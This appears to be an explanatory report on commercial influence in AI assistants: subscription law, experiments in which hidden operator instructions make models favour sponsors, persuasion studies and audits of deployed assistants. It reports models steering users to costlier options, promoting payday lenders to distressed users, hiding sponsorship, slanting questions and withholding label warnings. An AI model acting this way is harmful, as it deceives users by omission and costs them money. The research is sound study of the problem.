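A paid AI assistant that renews every month is sold online through a negative option, so ROSCA applies to it as it does to Prime. The operator must disclose the price and renewal terms before it takes a card number, and a user's click on "subscribe" doesn't excuse a failure to do so. This could be hard to do for an assistant that also handles purchases. If a user gives her card details to buy a lamp in the chat and the assistant later offers her a paid plan, the operator already has her billing information before it discloses the plan's terms, and Judge Chun's ruling suggests that this order matters.

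An Australian case shows how a company can add an assistant to a subscription that people already have. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over Microsoft 365, its office software, after the company added its assistant Copilot and raised the price. The annual fee for a personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleged that Microsoft led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept the increase or cancel, when they could have kept a cheaper plan without Copilot. Customers could find that plan only by starting to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds.

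According to the regulator, customers who started to cancel could keep the old price, while those who let the plan renew paid A$50 more. The case concerns software that includes an assistant, so it is weaker evidence about stand-alone plans such as ChatGPT's. The American cases described here involve shopping, care and health services, so they also provide little evidence of how AI companies treat their own subscribers.

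ROSCA also doesn't cover most cases in which users simply forget a subscription. It doesn't require an operator to remind users that a plan is about to renew, or to stop charging an account that nobody has opened for six months. An operator could explain its terms clearly, offer one-click cancellation and still collect money from people who have forgotten they subscribed, as the newspaper did. California's annual reminder would help some of them, though a user on a $20 monthly plan could pay $240 before it arrived.

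### When an assistant clicks "agree"

Consent becomes harder to judge when an assistant signs its user up for something. Suppose a user writes, "Order this lamp and get it here by Friday as cheaply as you can." At the checkout, delivery costs $5.99, or nothing with a free trial of a membership that renews at $14.99 a month. The assistant follows the instruction by taking the trial, but unless someone cancels, the user will be charged more in the second month than she saved on delivery.

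A user whose AI assistant accepts a subscription for her may well have a contract under American law. Under the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. But ROSCA specifically requires the consumer's express informed consent to the charge. In the Amazon case, Judge Chun refused to let the company use contract law to avoid ROSCA. He was deciding whether Prime counted as a negative option, so his reasoning only hints at how ROSCA would apply to software that clicks on someone's behalf.

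A seller could reasonably argue that the user did consent. She chose the assistant and told it to shop for her, and the seller showed the terms to whatever was using the page. The seller may be unable to tell whether a person was watching. If sellers had to bear the risk, they might block all assistants, including those that would protect their users.

The user can argue that she agreed only to buy a lamp. She never saw the renewal terms, and "as cheaply as you can" is weak evidence that she agreed to pay $14.99 a month indefinitely. Her argument would be weaker if she had told the assistant to accept free trials and cancel them in time, because she would then have known about this kind of charge and accepted the risk of a mistake. It would be weaker still if the assistant had shown her the price and renewal date and waited for a yes. Asking for approval this way seems the safest way to comply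 with ROSCA, though it adds an interruption that people use assistants to avoid.

ROSCA's other duties raise similar difficulties. The Amazon order defines a clear disclosure as one that reasonable consumers can easily notice and understand. Software can read small grey print as easily as a headline, so a page that would mislead most people might fully inform an assistant, which might then fail to pass the information on. An assistant could also work through all of Iliad in seconds, and a seller might claim that this makes cancelling simple. But customers without an assistant would still have to click through every page, and a seller could keep assistants out by demanding proof that a human is present.

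It is also unclear how much responsibility the assistant's operator would bear, especially if it earned a commission on the trial. In 2026 the FTC asked how outside companies that handle sign-ups and cancellations affect a seller's ability to comply. Kelley Drye gives payment processors and subscription management platforms as examples. An assistant that signs users up for services and cancels them does similar work, but it acts on the customer's instructions and may be paid by the seller.

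## Experiments on sponsored advice from AI models

When an AI assistant steers users toward a sponsor, it leaves little public evidence, so researchers study the practice by building their own sponsored assistants. Some experiments run a model through hundreds of simulated conversations and count how often it favours a sponsor. In others, people shop with a sponsored assistant and are then asked what they noticed. Because the researchers wrote the commercial instructions themselves, the results show what an operator could achieve with such instructions, not what any company has done.

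### A hint from the operator

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model received instructions from the site that a user wouldn't see, which named a few sponsoring airlines and suggested, but didn't require, that the model favour them. A simulated user then asked for help with a trip. The model could offer two flights, one of them from a sponsor at nearly twice the price of the other. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so a bias toward particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

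Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next in 70%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Newer models have since replaced all five. Rewording the hint made no significant difference.

On average, the models recommended the sponsor's flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of the time to users whose messages suggested a disadvantaged one. The gap widened when the models reasoned before answering, mostly because they recommended the sponsor's flight to privileged users more often.

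In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models how wealthy the user was and what commission the site earned. They then fitted the formula

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

where *c*<sub>s</sub> is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*<sub>n</sub> the price of the other one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A large *β* means that the model pays attention to what the extra cost means to this user, and a large *γ* means that it pays attention to what the site earns. Most models responded to the user's wealth. Their response to the commission was less consistent, although some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate.

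*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, and found the same pattern. For a user with $50,000, raising the commission from 1% to 20% increased the sponsored rate only from 78% to 82%, even though the site's commission on a $1,350 ticket rose from $13.50 to $270. At the 20% commission, the rate was 10% for a user with $500 and 90% for a user with $200,000. In Inderst and Ottaviani's models, a small payment causes only a small bias, but GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the sponsor nearly as much for a small payment as for a large one.

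Wu and colleagues also tried instructing the models to act only in the customer's interest. This reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations for many models, but usually raised it for GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, often to more than 90%. An operator who wants impartial advice therefore can't assume that asking a model for it will work.

The models can be partly defended on the grounds that they were only doing their job. A shop assistant whose manager suggests pushing a certain brand will usually push it, and nobody would call the assistant biased. But this does little to reassure users, because the operator writes the instructions and a mild suggestion was enough to sway the models.

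### What the models left out

In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsor's flight in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them.

The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any of these replies, but the models did mislead by omission. When they mentioned the sponsor's flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average. Older and weaker models accounted for most of these omissions, though Qwen 3 Next omitted the price 24% of the time. The models left out the airline's sponsorship far more often, in 65% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test, left out the sponsorship 98% of the time.

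The most worrying test involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the operator had instructed the model to promote certain payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model could have followed this instruction exactly without ever mentioning a lender. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted a lender in at most 1% of trials, while the other nine models in this test did so in at least 60%.

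A model that didn't promote a sponsor in one test could still do so in another. When a student asked for help with a maths problem, all ten models solved it, but Claude Opus 4.5 also promoted a sponsored study service in 25% of replies. GPT-5.1 never did this, but in another test it promoted payday lenders 71% of the time.

### Repeating the test and asking for a table

Maier and colleagues reran the experiments in May 2026 on ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten favoured the sponsor more often when the user seemed well off.

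The replication also shows that the exact percentages depend heavily on how replies are classified. In both studies, another AI model classified most of the replies. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three such judges, which put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. The judges disagreed even more about hidden sponsorship, which one found in 5% of replies and the other two in about a third. In an early attempt, the judge could also see the tested model's private reasoning. It found the word "sponsoring" there and counted the sponsorship as disclosed, although the user would never have seen it. Large differences between the tested models are therefore more reliable than any single figure, and the figures for hidden sponsorship are the least certain.

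The payday-loan result looks even worse in the replication. The ten downloadable models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers identified promotions by searching for keywords instead of using a judge. Their list included the phrase "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. They checked 30 replies and put this kind of error below 2%, but that sample is too small to be sure, because even if they had found no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. An error of that size would not overturn the finding.

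Maier and colleagues then tested how users could protect themselves. They added one short request to the user's message and changed nothing else.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored recommendations, ten downloadable models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
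| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The most successful request told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight as well as to make a table, although the paper's title attributes the improvement to the table. For the downloadable models, that rule alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The results suggest that a user who can state exactly what she wants will usually get it, even from a sponsored assistant. But someone choosing health insurance may not be able to reduce her needs to one sentence. A table also can't include a flight that the operator's search left out, a problem this experiment didn't test because the model was given both flights.

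Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to make such requests is the most effective response to sponsored advice. This would help those who learn, but it is subject to the curse of debiasing, because a user who can avoid steering by typing one more sentence has no reason to leave for an honest rival. Maier and colleagues also expect price-comparison services to limit how much extra a sponsored product can cost. They accept that neither remedy would do much for people in financial distress, who are in no position to shop around.

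### Tests of newer models

Few researchers have tested recent models for bias toward sponsors, and the results are mixed. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 downloadable models, released between August 2025 and August 2026, as agents that book and buy for a user. In one version of the task, the selling platform moved a more expensive product to the top of the results and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you". This shifted the agents' choices only slightly.

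The results may differ from those of the flight tests because Liu's label appeared on the seller's page, while Wu and colleagues put their hint in the operator's instructions, which models generally give more weight. Liu's simulated users had also told their agents to take the cheapest option that met their needs, much like the rule that worked so well for Maier and colleagues. Liu notes that a similar benchmark, CAVEAT, found a much larger effect, so the finding isn't settled even for labels on a seller's page.

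In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For? Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied the party for whom a shopping agent acted and found that the assigned role induced sponsorship bias. If this is right, an assistant that works well for a user who brings it to a shop might give worse advice when the shop runs it.

A model can also slant its advice without any sponsor. *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026) put 220 contested questions to six recent models, such as whether a small software team should choose one technical standard or another. The researchers first forced each model to pick a side, then checked whether its other replies favored that side. The models could argue for either side almost equally well when asked to, but their advice leaned toward the side they had picked. An operator that tested only whether its assistant could make a fair case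 for each of two products might therefore miss a bias in its recommendations.

### Steering through the question

An assistant can also steer users before it recommends anything, by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this in September with gpt-6-sol, a much newer OpenAI model than those in the flight tests.

In Li's example, two pairs of headphones score the same for battery life. Pair A scores 9 out of 10 on another quality, say sound, but only 4 for comfort. Pair B scores 4 for sound and 10 for comfort. If B's maker is the sponsor, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" One customer cares mostly about sound, then comfort, then battery life. Another cares mostly about comfort. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant recommends B to both. On Li's scale of how well a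 product suits a customer, B is better for the second customer (0.80 against 0.53 for A), but A would have been better for the first (0.76 against 0.52 for B). The two conversations are identical, so a reader could not tell which customer had received bad advice.

In the experiment, gpt-6-sol asked a simulated shopper one question. In a separate conversation, the same model recommended a product with no information about the sponsor. When the question was neutral, the recommender chose the sponsor's product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). The figure stayed at 40% when Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale but also told it to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsor's main strength and leave out the rival's. These slanted questions left 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off.

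An AI judge reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It detected the slant only when it also assessed the questions. Anyone checking an assistant for bias would therefore have to look at the whole conversation.

This small experiment used invented shoppers and nearly identical sets of products, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a real shop. The mild hint had no effect, which contrasts with the flight tests. But Li's hint explicitly asked the model to stay helpful, and asking a fair question is a different task from choosing between two flights, so the contrast doesn't establish that newer models are harder to sway.

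### Whether shoppers notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest experiment on how shoppers respond to sponsored advice, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

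Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score below is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
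| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that concealed its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect. The chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally did not outperform the search page by a statistically significant margin. This is relevant to current assistants because most of the ads that companies have announced so far appear beside or between parts of an answer and do not change its wording.

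Persuasion had a far larger effect, and much of it consisted of making the other books sound dull. The chatbot added caveats and warnings to its descriptions of unsponsored books much more often than to those of sponsored ones, and it described many unsponsored books in a flat, perfunctory way. These two habits predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than anything the chatbot said in favour of the sponsored book, so a shopper watching for exaggerated praise would miss them. The chatbot rarely made things up. The researchers didn't control which tactics it used in each conversation, so they can't be sure that these two caused the choices.

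All five models persuaded people about equally well, although Wu and colleagues had found large differences between models. This is probably because Salvi and colleagues directly instructed the models to persuade, which left less room for the models' behavior to differ. With only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences.

### What labels and concealment changed

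The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so they don't prove that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with a different group of participants. Even a 12-point fall would have left the persuasive chatbot producing far more sponsored choices than the search page.

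An earlier experiment suggests that people often miss labels. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot. For some of them, it embedded personalised ads in its answers. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% noticed no ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy when it disclosed them. An operator that labels its ads clearly could therefore lose some of its users' trust to a rival that doesn't, which is one more reason not to expect competition to produce clear labels.

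Most people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment never became suspicious. Only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did could usually name the books it was promoting. People might notice bias even less in everyday use, since nobody asks them after a shopping session whether the assistant was biased.

Concealing the persuasion made it less effective. Compared with placement alone, open persuasion added 34 percentage points to the share of sponsored choices, while covert persuasion added 14. An operator worried about its reputation would have to give up more than half of the extra sales to cut the detection score from 18% to under 10%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many users would leave if they noticed, which a single-session experiment can't measure.

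### Did people regret what they chose?

Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three persuasive conditions, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

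Persuasion may well have done these readers no harm, since they liked the books it led them to as much as other people liked theirs. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, the researchers chose the sponsored ones at random, and a more expensive book cost participants nothing extra, so a sponsored book was about as good as any other. But sellers in real markets may pay for recommendations because their product is overpriced or would not sell on its merits.

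Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested what happens when the promoted product is certain to be worse. Their 3,700 participants included investors, human advisers and people who stood in for a bank. Each investor decided how much play money to invest in each of six periods, knowing that the researchers would convert the final sum into real money. The investor then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. For an investor who puts in *x* each period, the final value is proportional to

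$$(x - \beta)(1 - \alpha)$$

where *β* is the fee on each purchase and *α* the share that the fund takes at the end. Fund A charged 2 units and 9%, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. Someone investing 100 units kept 98 × 0.91, or 89.2, with A and 94 × 0.97, or 91.2, with B. Someone investing 45 did better with A. Because the index affected both funds equally, no movement in the market could make the worse fund come out ahead.

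The researchers told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one of the two funds, which they picked at random.

| Adviser | Investors who chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors who chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
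| Human paid a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot could therefore greatly help or harm investors, depending on its instructions. An investor equally likely to get either version of the neutral chatbot would choose the better fund about 61% of the time, slightly less often than with no advice. The same model identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked it to, so the harm didn't come from a lack of ability.

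Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference, though the disclosure was vague. Investors learned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn it. The chatbot had more influence than the human advisers, most of whom were ordinary participants. Professional financial advisers narrowed the gap in a smaller test but didn't close it.

The stakes were tiny. Based on the fees and the index's average growth, the worse fund would have cost the two investors in the example only about 4 to 6 pence each. People might check more carefully before choosing a pension, as Balzer and Young's model of exploitation would predict. The experiment is closer to the many small purchases that people use an assistant for because they aren't worth much thought.

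### Expensive brands without a sponsor

AI assistants may lead people to spend more even when nobody has sponsored their advice. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers told to steer people toward more expensive products.

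All three groups with an assistant spent more than the search group, and the increase was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average. Amazon's customers did not rate the more expensive clothes any higher, although their ratings are a crude measure of quality. Zac and Gal report that people who used assistants spent more even though they trusted them less than the search group trusted search, and found the task harder. General wariness of an assistant may therefore do little to protect people against a particular recommendation.

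The ordinary assistants had no instruction to raise spending. Zac and Gal trace much of the effect to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour bestsellers, while the assistants favoured established brands, which often charge more for their name. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of three commercial models, suggests when this is likely. The models always recommended the well-known brand if products looked identical, but that advantage disappeared when the descriptions included any difference in quality. Brand names may therefore matter most for products like plain black T-shirts, where an assistant has little else to compare and the cheapest one would often be good enough.

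Steering is harder to detect because a model might tend to recommend expensive brands even if no seller had paid. An operator on commission would also earn slightly more from this tendency without having planned it, and would have to spend money to correct it.

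## What deployed assistants promise and what audits find

In most of these experiments, researchers told the assistant to favour a sponsor. With the assistants people use every day, outsiders can see the operator's promises and the assistant's answers, but not the instructions or payments behind those answers.

### What OpenAI promises

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads are limited to the Free plan and the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no ads, and neither do the plans for businesses and schools. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI also promises not to show ads to users it believes are under 18, not to place them beside sensitive topics such as health and politics, and not to give advertisers access to anyone's chats.

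The most important promise about steering is answer independence, meaning that advertisers do not influence the assistant's own answers. OpenAI says it optimises answers to be most helpful to the user, labels every ad as sponsored and keeps ads visually separate from answers. In January it had also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would put users' trust ahead of revenue, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

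The way OpenAI selects ads gives this promise some support. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply and another finds the ads. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to read the chat and suggest candidate ads. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser's payment to change an individual reply. It wouldn't stop commercial aims from influencing the model earlier, for example if OpenAI chose between two versions of ChatGPT partly by which led to more ad clicks. No public evidence shows that OpenAI does this.

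### What has changed since February

OpenAI has barely changed the wording of its promise since it launched ads, but it has greatly expanded the audience for them. At first, only logged-in adults in the United States saw ads. By May, advertisers there could also reach people who weren't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*, and by October ads were available in 89 countries.

The ads have also moved beyond the space below an answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. In September the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT's answers are independent presumably doesn't cover what a Sponsored Agent recommends.

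OpenAI has also changed how it explains its choice of ads. In February it said that if several advertisers were suitable, it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. It now tells advertisers that it runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", so bids count as well. Usually in such an auction, the operator multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the advertiser with the highest result wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one hotel bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, the second wins with a score of 2.4 against 2.0 and pays $2.50.

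The change in what advertisers pay for is the one most likely to affect answers. At launch, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. OpenAI introduced payment per click in May, and by the end of August most campaigns either used it or aimed for an outcome such as a purchase.

The answer above an ad can affect OpenAI's revenue if the advertiser pays per click, but not if it pays per view. Suppose a click costs $4, the middle of the range OpenAI recommends for a first bid, and 15 of every 1,000 views lead to a click. OpenAI then earns $60 per 1,000 views, the same as at launch. If answers became slightly less conclusive and 20 users clicked to find out more, it would earn $80. OpenAI therefore has a motive to weaken its answers, which it didn't have in February, but this doesn't prove that it has done so.

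ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue rose from $100 million in late March to $1 billion at the end of August. After Cyber Monday on November 30, it was $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure projects a seasonal peak over a whole year, so the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion, or about $1.70 a year per weekly user, is a better guide.

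In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is some evidence that users don't mind the labelled ads, but it can't rule out steering, because users who don't notice steering have no reason to lose trust.

### What other operators promise

Qiu and Mei's survey, current to May 2026, also compares the official statements of OpenAI's rivals:

| Assistant | Ads and purchases | The operator's stated policy |
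|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the overview | Ads compete in Google's existing auctions |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Ads below the answer | A short introduction explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
| Meta AI | Shopping mode | Chats may affect which ads people see on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the assistant | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
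| Anthropic's Claude | No ads | Advertisers do not influence answers, and Claude makes no unrequested product placements |

These policies differ in how much they rule out. Qiu and Mei found no official Meta statement disclosing paid placement in Meta AI's answers, but the lack of a disclosure is weaker than a promise not to sell placement. According to Fortune (2026), Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app, which leaves it free to add them later. Anthropic's commitment is the broadest of the five.

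Amazon has made its shopping assistant harder to avoid. Shoppers used to click an icon to open Rufus, the earlier assistant. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that its replacement, Alexa for Shopping, would answer some searches by default. More shoppers will therefore get advice from the marketplace's own assistant without choosing to use it.

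Commissions are harder to compare. Google, Microsoft and Perplexity all let users buy through an assistant, but the policies Qiu and Mei list cover ads and rankings and give no commission rates. A ban on paying to appear in Perplexity's product listings, for example, wouldn't by itself rule out a fee on each completed sale, so an operator could keep every promise about advertisers and still earn more when its users buy more.

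### Asking for a recommendation three times

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough audit of product advice, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 shopping questions, such as which phone has the best camera, from public collections of real chatbot conversations. They put each question three times to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and to the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that software developers use. They collected 1,536 responses in September 2026 through Dutch internet connections, without logging in to either chatbot.

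ChatGPT sounded much surer than its rivals, but its picks varied more from one attempt to the next. It expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of products two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. If each answer listed five products, two ChatGPT answers would share only one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

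Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't test for paid steering, and the variation they found would make such a test difficult. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain phone in 18% of answers when nobody has paid. By a standard statistical calculation, an auditor would need about 200 answers with payment and 200 without to detect a rise to 30%. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 6,000 of each. An outsider also can't tell which answers belong in which group, because operators don't publish a list of payments that affect answers.

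OpenAI's option to turn off ads could allow a partial test. An auditor could open many free accounts, turn off ads in a random half, and ask the same questions in each account. If answers differed between the two groups by more than chance would predict, ordinary model error would be a poor explanation. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out a bias that OpenAI had built into the model during training, because that bias would affect both groups.

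Auditors also need to test the product that consumers use. On average, the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their cited websites, even though the researchers sent each question to the developer version less than a second after capturing the consumer version's answer. The two may run different models, so the researchers couldn't identify the cause of the difference. Whatever the cause, an operator could pass a test of its developer version while consumers saw something quite different.

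### Auditing the ads themselves

Labelled ads are easier to study than answers. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues, who created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts. They found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads and that most ads were for consumer goods. An audit of this kind doesn't show whether the advertisers' money affected the answers.

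Ads can also reach an assistant without going through its operator. Many assistants connect to outside tools, such as a product search service, and some of these tools insert ads into the data they return. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines 6,499 such ads from 226 servers and checks each for five pieces of information about its commercial nature. About 42% of the ads had none. Ads in separate data fields had an average of three, while ads marked only within the text had about one.

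An assistant that received an unmarked ad might repeat it as ordinary information. The user would then get paid advice, but the assistant's operator might not have known about the ad or earned anything from it. The researchers measured what the tools sent to assistants, so their figures don't show how often such ads changed a recommendation.

### False "Made in USA" labels

Erie Meyer and Zachary Harris of Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy tested whether shopping assistants warn people about false labels. According to HotHardware, they questioned Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky about products with "Made in USA" in the title and a foreign origin in the small print. The assistants could spot the contradiction when asked, but they didn't reliably mention it to shoppers. Digital Citizen's *Study Claims Amazon and Walmart AI Assistants Fail to Warn Shoppers*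 gives examples but not the number of products tested, so it is unclear how common the failure is.

When the researchers asked Alexa for items such as boots "made in the USA", it said it lacked access to that information. When they asked for products "in the USA", it listed items of American origin. The Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute got the same result, according to PPC Land. Questions about goods made in China also received fuller answers.

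The assistants could read the conflicting details, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Alexa's different answers suggest that Amazon may have set up a filter that reacts to the phrase "made in the USA". Amazon could want such a filter to protect sales or to avoid vouching for a legal claim it hadn't checked. Inside Retail's *Amazon, Walmart AI detect ‘made in USA’ fraud but do not flag* reported that the assistants gave business reasons for not doing more about false labels. Those replies are weak evidence, because a chatbot can make up a plausible account of its owner's policy.

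None of this shows that a seller paid to have warnings withheld. But a marketplace that takes a share of each sale has its own reason to withhold them, because it can lose money when its assistant warns a shopper. If Amazon or Walmart withheld warnings for that reason, it would be steering shoppers by omission. The assistants' answers alone can't show whether either company did this.

### ChatGPT as a poor salesman

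*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) appears at first to be the most reassuring study. Tannenbaum searched old conversations with OpenAI's models for requests such as "which should I buy" and found 279. Of the first replies, 63 contained a phrase such as "best option", and none contained a phrase that pushed the user toward a transaction, such as "add to cart" or "start a trial".

He then examined 1,050 pairs of answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini to 383 shopping prompts monitored in 2026. In this sample, GPT-5.4 never used a transaction phrase when the prompt asked for a recommendation, but it used one in about 10% of its answers to prompts that already mentioned buying or booking.

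The method has little power to detect steering, because it only matches words. An assistant could recommend an overpriced flight every time without ever writing "book now". The old conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, so they could only serve as a baseline, and a poor one, because their prompts came from ordinary users while the 2026 prompts came from companies tracking their brands.

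Tannenbaum also had GPT-5 nano, a small model, handle five invented shopping problems, first as a general assistant and then as a sales representative. As an assistant it proposed a next step, such as a trial or a quote, in two cases, and as a sales representative it did so in all five. It clearly chose the right product in three cases in each role. As a sales representative, it recommended a 24-month contract to a customer who wanted an office but said they might outgrow it after six months. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

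Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent, so it benefits if shops believe they need something more persuasive than ChatGPT. He discloses the connection and is careful about the limits of his data. His results suggest that ChatGPT doesn't push products hard by default, but they don't show whose products it favors or why.

### Evidence of drift and the records that could show it

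Public evidence shows that OpenAI has moved its advertising closer to the moment of purchase, but there is no public evidence that ChatGPT's answers have changed along with it. None of these audits compares answers to the same questions before and after an operator began taking money from sellers, and ordinary variation between answers could easily hide a modest change. The lack of evidence therefore only weakly supports the operators' promises.

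An outsider would need several kinds of internal records to test those promises properly:

- **Instructions and filters.** Dated copies would show whether an operator had told its assistant to favour a seller or avoid a subject. For Alexa, the reasons staff gave for any filter on "made in the USA" would matter as much as the filter itself.
- **Training and release decisions.** These would show whether an operator rewarded a model for clicks, sales or revenue, or used those figures to choose which version to release. In the Prime case, similar records revealed that Amazon had tested clearer screens and withdrawn them after sign-ups fell.
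- **Experiments with and without ads.** An operator can randomly assign millions of users to see ads or not, then compare the answers they receive and what they buy. This would come close to measuring Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence directly.
- **Search and ranking logs.** In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, the developer version of ChatGPT found an average of 37 web pages per question and cited about three. Logs from the consumer version could show why a product dropped out along the way.
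- **Contracts with sellers.** Commission rates and side agreements would show which recommendations earned the operator more, and an auditor could then check whether those products appeared more often than their quality and price would justify.

Some of this may become available in Europe. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, OpenAI must now submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data.

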